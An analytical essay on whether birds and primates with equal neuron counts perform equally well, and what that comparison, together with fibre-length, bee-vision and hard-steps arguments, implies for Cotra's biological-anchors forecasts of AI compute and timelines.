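Larger animals usually have larger brains. A large body needs more brain tissue to regulate it, process sensory information and control movement, so a species might have a large brain for reasons unrelated to intelligence. It might still do better in tests because it has sharper eyes or more skilful hands.

*The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1999 study in which Beran, Gibson and Rumbaugh tested 116 animals from 12 primate genera on how well they adjusted when a previously rewarded choice was no longer rewarded. Scores correlated at 0.83 with brain volume and 0.87 with body size, so the results cannot show which of the two mattered. With only 12 genera, a correlation of 0.83 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the genera as independent when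 related animals tend to share both large brains and high scores. The study apparently did not correct for this.

Correcting brain size for body size does not solve the problem. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body, gives elephants about the same score as squirrels and puts capuchin monkeys above great apes. Deaner and colleagues found in 2007 that absolute brain size predicted primates' test performance better than measures corrected for body size.

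*Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (Song, Heldstab and colleagues, 2026) studied the functions of the brain together. Brain size predicted body size most strongly, and predicted sensory abilities, motor abilities and cognition about equally well. Brain size was therefore still linked to cognition, but cognition had evolved so closely with the senses and movement that brain size is not a specific measure of intelligence. Neuron counts have the same problem, since neurons also control muscles and process what an animal sees.

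### What bird and mammal brains have in common

Researchers have found more order in the bird pallium than its blob-like appearance suggests. According to Güntürkün and colleagues, the parts that process sensory information have layers and columns much like those of the mammalian cortex, and they make up more than half of the pallium. The parts that combine information and plan actions consist of nuclei instead. One of these, the nidopallium caudolaterale, supports planning and working memory, as the prefrontal cortex does in mammals.

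Some biologists conclude that the two regions evolved separately, because they develop from different parts of the embryonic pallium. Others trace ancestry through types of neuron instead of embryonic position, and on that view some bird and mammal circuits could have a common origin. The genetic evidence is mixed. In two song-related nuclei of songbirds, the genes that help to set a neuron's identity resemble those in a part of the mammalian pallium outside the neocortex. The genes more directly involved in the neuron's activity resemble those of cortical neurons, so similar circuits can apparently develop from different parts of the pallium.

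Güntürkün and colleagues propose that complex cognition needs four things, all of which they find in both groups:

- many neurons in the associative areas, which lie between the senses and movement;
- a region that works like the prefrontal cortex;
- a dense supply to the associative areas of fibres that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from success and failure;
- flexible patterns of activity that hold information in working memory.

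Crows may manage with so few neurons because they have about as many associative neurons as a chimpanzee has in its prefrontal cortex. Chimpanzees also have associative neurons elsewhere, though, so this comparison makes the two species look closer than they are. A pigeon's pallium has an overall network similar to a mammal's, but pigeons learn more slowly than crows and parrots and have fewer associative neurons than crows. Neuron numbers therefore seem to matter among animals with broadly similar brains.

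If the list is right, complex thought doesn't require a layered cortex, but other parts of the brain's design can vary less. This would be a narrower conclusion than that any architecture works given enough neurons. The authors call their list speculative and leave open whether it applies to invertebrates. Octopuses, McCaslin's example of capable invertebrates, would be an obvious test.

### The length of the brain's wiring

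Neuron counts leave out the brain's fibres. In AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain*, McCaslin estimated that the human brain's fibres total about 850,000 km. Roughly 80% of this length is short local connections, averaging 0.68 mm, and the other 20% is insulated fibres that are probably several centimetres long.

McCaslin compared two estimates of the total length of short fibres in the cerebral cortex. The first used measurements of rodent brain tissue, which gave 10 to 40 mm of outgoing fibre (axon) and 4 mm of dendrite per neuron. Multiplying the minimum total of 14 mm by the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex gives about 220,000 km. The second used digital reconstructions of 2,130 human pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex. McCaslin allowed about 23 mm per neuron, which gives between 240,000 and 310,000 km for all the pyramidal neurons in the cortex.

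The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on which values McCaslin used. Only 243 of the reconstructed neurons had any axon recorded, and many of those axons were incomplete. Their average length was 11.5 mm, but the lengths clustered around 0.1 mm and 20 mm, and McCaslin used 20 mm as the more realistic figure. The second method would give only about 160,000 to 200,000 km with the plain average, and the first would give about 700,000 km with its maximum of 40 mm instead of its minimum. McCaslin also could not fully reconstruct how the rodent researchers had calculated fibre length per neuron, and accepted their result partly because it agreed with the second method, so the two methods are not independent checks.

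McCaslin did not check the rest of the total with a second method, so the total is best read as a rough indication of scale. She estimated about 400,000 km for the cerebellum, mostly by multiplying its 50 billion granule cells by 6.6 mm each. The figures for the long fibres came from a 2003 study in which Marner and colleagues measured samples of white matter and estimated 149,000 km for women and 176,000 km for men.

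McCaslin wanted the total as a guide to the resources that communication requires, which Cotra's FLOP/s figure leaves out because it counts only operations. Communication accounts for four fifths of the energy used in the human cortex, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Two computers that perform the same number of operations per second could likewise differ greatly in how long their processors wait for data.

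AI Impacts had earlier estimated the brain's communication in "traversed edges per second", a benchmark for how fast a computer can follow links in a network. McCaslin thought the benchmark's networks might not resemble the brain's, and hoped that knowing the mix of short and long fibres would help describe the brain's communication more accurately. Which kind would take more resources to imitate depends on the hardware. The lengths should be most useful for machines with many processors working in parallel. Engineers would also need to know how much information the fibres carry, because length gives only the distance a signal travels.

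## What the findings mean for compute forecasts, and who has used them

To use McCaslin's result, a forecaster would have to argue that birds and primates with equal numbers of neurons in the whole brain are about equally intelligent despite their different brain architectures, so more than one architecture works. The forecaster would then have to infer that workable architectures are fairly common, that engineers with enough computing power should be able to find one, and that the amount of computation the brain does is therefore a reasonable guide to how much an AI needs. Each step adds uncertainty to a survey result that was already weak.

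### From two kinds of brain to a machine

Natural selection refined bird and mammal brains separately for more than 300 million years. Equal performance would show that at least two good designs exist, but not how many poor ones arose along the way. The two designs are also not fully independent, because birds and primates share pyramidal cells and most of the brain below the pallium.

AI Impacts suggested that comparing the mammalian cerebellum with the cerebral cortex could be more informative than comparing birds with mammals. The cerebellum and cortex have different cell types and organisation, and they resemble each other far less than a mammal's cortex resembles a bird's pallium. If the cerebellum contributes much to thinking, very different tissues can do similar work. McCaslin also considered whether the extra cerebellar tissue in large-brained mammals might simply be a poor use of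 space. Elephants have about 250 billion neurons in the cerebellum but are not cleverer than people, so a cerebellar neuron probably adds much less to intelligence than a cortical one.

Neurons are also the wrong unit for Cotra's purposes. Her figure of 10^15 FLOP/s comes from counting signals at synapses, and two brains with equal numbers of neurons can differ in how many synapses each neuron has and how often it fires. Energy use gives some idea of how large the difference might be. In mammals, a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses about ten times as much energy as one in the cerebellum. Parrots have on average 62% of their neurons in the pallium, while primates have about 19% in the cortex. If bird neurons use as much energy as mammalian ones, and all neurons outside the pallium or cortex use as little as cerebellar ones, a parrot's brain would use about 2.4 times as much energy as a primate's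 with the same number of neurons. If the number of operations rises with energy use, a primate that performed only as well as a parrot per neuron would have performed better per operation.

Knowing precisely how bird and primate brains compare would hardly change the forecast. If one group needed only half as many neurons for the same ability, its smaller-brained animal should have matched the other group's larger-brained animal, but this happened in neither group. Taken at face value, the survey therefore limits the difference between the two designs to about a factor of two. Under Cotra's assumptions, doubling or halving the FLOP needed for training shifts the date when developers can afford it by roughly a year. Joseph Carlsmith's range for the compute needed to match the brain is much wider, spanning a factor of 10,000, though he judged in a summary for Open Philanthropy that 10^15 FLOP/s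 is more likely than not enough.

Cotra is most interested in the gap between brains and machines. Comparing two animals cannot measure that gap, but comparing bees with computer vision models comes closer. Cotra had supported her estimate by noting that vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. An intern at Open Philanthropy then tested this on a harder task, learning categories from very few examples. In a 2004 experiment, bees flew through a maze and had to choose which of four pictures belonged to the same category as a sample, such as a landscape or a star-shaped flower. They were right about 60% of the time, which the intern converted to about 55% for a choice among five. A machine learning model scored 72.8% on a similar five-way task. By the intern's estimates, the bee used about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per picture and the model about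 2 × 10^7, a thousandth as much.

Putting that factor into Cotra's model moves the median date from about 2050 to about 2035. The intern recommended moving it only to 2045, for good reasons. The estimate for the bee assumes it spends five seconds on each picture, which was close to a guess. Engineers had trained the image model for this task alone, whereas a bee's brain does many other things. The experimenters had also trained the bees only to match identical pictures. The bee comparison is therefore no more reliable than McCaslin's, but it measures something Cotra's model needs.

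Another argument, from Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, is a reason to expect little from any comparison between animals. Kokotajlo argued that natural selection produces complex, efficient designs whether or not simple ones would work. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth harder, so selection favours efficiency that an engineer with a large power supply can do without. He used flight as a precedent. Inventors did not understand how birds soar or steer, and their aircraft were far less efficient than birds, but powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo thought the corresponding variables for AI were network size and training length.

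If Kokotajlo is right, a large primate advantage in McCaslin's survey would not have been a strong reason for pessimism about AI either. It would have shown that a certain architecture is valuable when the brain has to fit in a small skull. He called flight weak evidence because it is one case and he had not checked whether other inventions followed the same pattern.

### Hard steps and the evolution anchor

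McCaslin's study is most closely linked to AI forecasting by the question of how much the evolution of intelligence depended on luck. The physicist Brandon Carter required a hard step to be both improbable and essential to an evolutionary outcome. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) describes a further condition, from John Barrow and Frank Tipler, that a hard step must have happened only once. By that standard, an ability that birds and primates evolved separately cannot be a hard step.

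In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom examined the argument that engineers should be able to create intelligence because blind evolution did. They objected that every observer has intelligent ancestors, even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, and McCaslin took up this objection. What we can infer from our own existence depends on unsettled rules for reasoning about observers. Under the "self-sampling assumption", we reason as if we were a random member of the set of all observers, so our having intelligent ancestors is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The "self-indication assumption" adds that we should favour theories on which more observers exist. This makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, even before we consider evidence from fossils or living animals.

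The evidence from birds matters mainly to people who reject this addition. Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they could exist on a planet without intelligent birds. Suppose bird intelligence appears on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and both seem equally likely beforehand. Finding it on Earth makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. Shulman and Bostrom did this calculation for echolocation, and it applies to bird intelligence in the same way.

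This argument requires birds to be intelligent, but not to match primates that have the same number of neurons. McCaslin's comparison is a more specific test of whether some rare accident improved the primate brain after the primate and bird lineages split. If one did, primates should outperform birds with the same number of neurons. Equal performance is evidence against such an accident, at least up to the level of a small monkey.

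A lucky step could still have come before the bird and primate lineages split. Both inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and perhaps also some obscure feature that made large brains possible. For example, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins already present in a common ancestor. Including octopuses in the comparison moves the shared starting point back to a wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, but that animal already had neurons.

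Evolution could also have been lucky later, in getting from the abilities of a crow or a monkey to those of a human. In a set of slides, Shulman listed this possibility alongside a fortunate common ancestor and the simpler explanation that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily. A bird's brain might use methods that do not extend to human thought, just as a chess program cannot do much besides play chess. But the lack of a second human-level species is weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so.

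The timing of evolution gives some information about these later steps. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who each have an hour to open several locks by trial and error. If we hear only from those who succeed, the hard locks all seem to have taken about equally long, even if one would normally take a century. The time left at the end is also about as long. Earth has roughly a billion habitable years left, which suggests fewer than eight hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom inferred that at most one of them came after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, about 6 million years ago.

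Cotra's evolution anchor covers a single history of animal life. If that history involved extraordinary luck, repeating it once would probably fail, and the anchor should be higher. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt describe how the forecaster Ege Erdil estimated how much higher. Erdil used a model of Hanson's in which about one planet in 10^20 gives rise to an expanding civilisation, typically after about six hard steps.

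Lengthening one history is far more efficient than running the 10^20 repetitions this might seem to require, because the chance of completing n hard steps in time t rises as t^n while success remains unlikely. With six steps, making the history about 2,000 times as long raises the chance by a factor of 10^20. With three steps, the low end of Hanson's range, the history would have to be about 5 million times as long. Erdil concluded that the adjustment was probably within six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor from 10^41 FLOP to as much as 10^47.

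Erdil also made a case for no adjustment. If hard steps are about evenly spaced, the last one came around 300 million years ago. The abilities most relevant to general intelligence may have appeared only in the last 10 million years, in which case they did not depend on a recent hard step. McCaslin's comparison cannot settle this, because the bird and mammal lineages separated at about the time of that supposed last step, so both might have benefited from it, and evidence from small monkeys does not show what happened in apes during the last 10 million years. The even spacing is also only an average, and Shulman and Bostrom's limit allows one recent hard step.

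An increase of six orders of magnitude would delay the evolution anchor by about 24 years, since each factor of ten adds four years once spending reaches its ceiling. Cotra gave the anchor only 10% of the weight, so her median would barely change. The compute needed for a single repetition of evolution is uncertain by far more than six orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, depending mainly on how detailed each simulated neuron had to be. They thought engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but they could not tell whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

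### Who used the study

Scott Alexander drew explicit conclusions about AI in a 2019 Slate Star Codex post that credited AI Impacts without naming McCaslin. He saw no particular reason for AI to imitate the columns of the primate cortex, since birds did equally well per neuron without them. That is reasonable if birds and primates do perform equally well per neuron, although anatomists have since described columns in the sensory parts of the bird pallium.

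Alexander also expected that AIs that work like animal brains would improve roughly in proportion to their computing power. The survey cannot support this because it compared only two brain sizes, and many curves fit two points as well as a straight line does. As an example, McCaslin had used a logarithmic relationship, in which each doubling of neurons adds the same amount of intelligence. When a reader asked about octopuses, Alexander conceded that he would have "oversold" the theory if it did not apply to invertebrates.

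He was still interested in the idea in March 2025, when an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) presented neuron number as a better predictor of animal intelligence than brain size. As in the 2019 post, he used neuron counts for the cerebral cortex, whereas McCaslin had matched whole-brain totals.

Kokotajlo and Shulman both gave feedback on McCaslin's study, but neither Kokotajlo's essay on birds and planes nor the bee comparison cites it. This does not suggest that either author rejected the study. Kokotajlo was writing about birds as flying animals, and the intern who wrote the bee comparison needed an animal that had performed the same kind of task as a machine. Cotra and Carlsmith didn't need the study for their calculations either, since both started from the human brain.

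McCaslin took a more direct part in the debate over Cotra's report in 2023, mentoring Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt in a programme run by Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. They spent about ten hours a week for two months reviewing the report's evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt later posted the result as an unpolished draft, and its conclusions are theirs rather than McCaslin's.

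Ahuja and Schmidt began by collecting criticisms. One, from *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, was that repeating evolution would require simulating an environment as well as brains. They calculated that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft or a detailed model of the atmosphere for a billion years would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible beside 10^41. Another critic proposed simulating living things and their surroundings down to the molecule, which brought the total to 10^60.

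Ahuja and Schmidt then developed a method of Erdil's that starts from energy instead of neurons. Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information, sets a maximum for the computation that this energy could support. Erdil reduced this maximum to account for inefficiency and for energy that evolution did not use, and arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

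Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human. They assumed that the average joule reaching Earth supported less computation than a joule used by a person. They got an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP when they based the conversion on the energy the whole body consumes, and 6 × 10^40 when they based it on the brain alone. Their best guesses were much lower, about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37, close to Cotra's long-horizon anchor.

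The upper bounds are only slightly below Cotra's 10^41, and they are less secure than the method makes them seem. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, the energy Earth receives in a billion years would be enough for about 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times the higher bound. The published figures must therefore depend on large further reductions, which are much harder to estimate than the energy Earth receives.

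Ahuja and Schmidt also had doubts, and called the conversion of energy into FLOP "very weird". They noted that, by Cotra's figures, our ancestors' nervous systems performed about as much computation every couple of seconds as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. They found it hard to believe that such a number captured what evolution needed to produce intelligence.

### The record of Cotra's forecast

Cotra's median date of 2052 is still decades away, but forecasters can already check the trends behind it. Alexander did so in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, using John Crox's review of Tom Davidson's 2023 update to the model. Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the expected rate compounds to about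 600-fold and the observed rate to about 140,000-fold.

The forecasts were nearly right about spending and the price of computation. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year. The actual rate was about 200%, a tripling every year. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall. When Crox reran Davidson's model with the observed rates, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

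Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition that implied a gain of about 70% a year. She lowered that figure, but even the original would have been much too low. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that image task, while much remained to be found at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

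Cotra's choice of anchors mattered less. According to Astral Codex Ten, dropping every anchor except the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. McCaslin's question about brain design therefore concerned a part of the forecast that contributed little to its late date.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives a still higher estimate of algorithmic progress, about sixfold a year. At that rate, better algorithms would have contributed more than the growth in computation. But by Crox's figures, computation contributed slightly more, at 3.6-fold a year against threefold for algorithms.

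Scale and design are hard to separate in AI because each helps the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky had criticised Cotra's method, arguing that new kinds of algorithm would make the anchors irrelevant. Shulman replied that researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computation fairly quickly, so better hardware drives much of the progress in software. If Shulman is right, some of the progress that forecasters credit to better design is an indirect effect of scale.

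Rapid algorithmic progress is compatible with bird and primate brains performing equally well. Forecasters measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation engineers need to train a system to a given level, whereas McCaslin compared what fully developed brains can do with a given number of neurons. AI designs were also young, with many improvements left to find. Evolution had refined bird and primate brains for hundreds of millions of years, so they could have reached a similar standard even if design matters a great deal.
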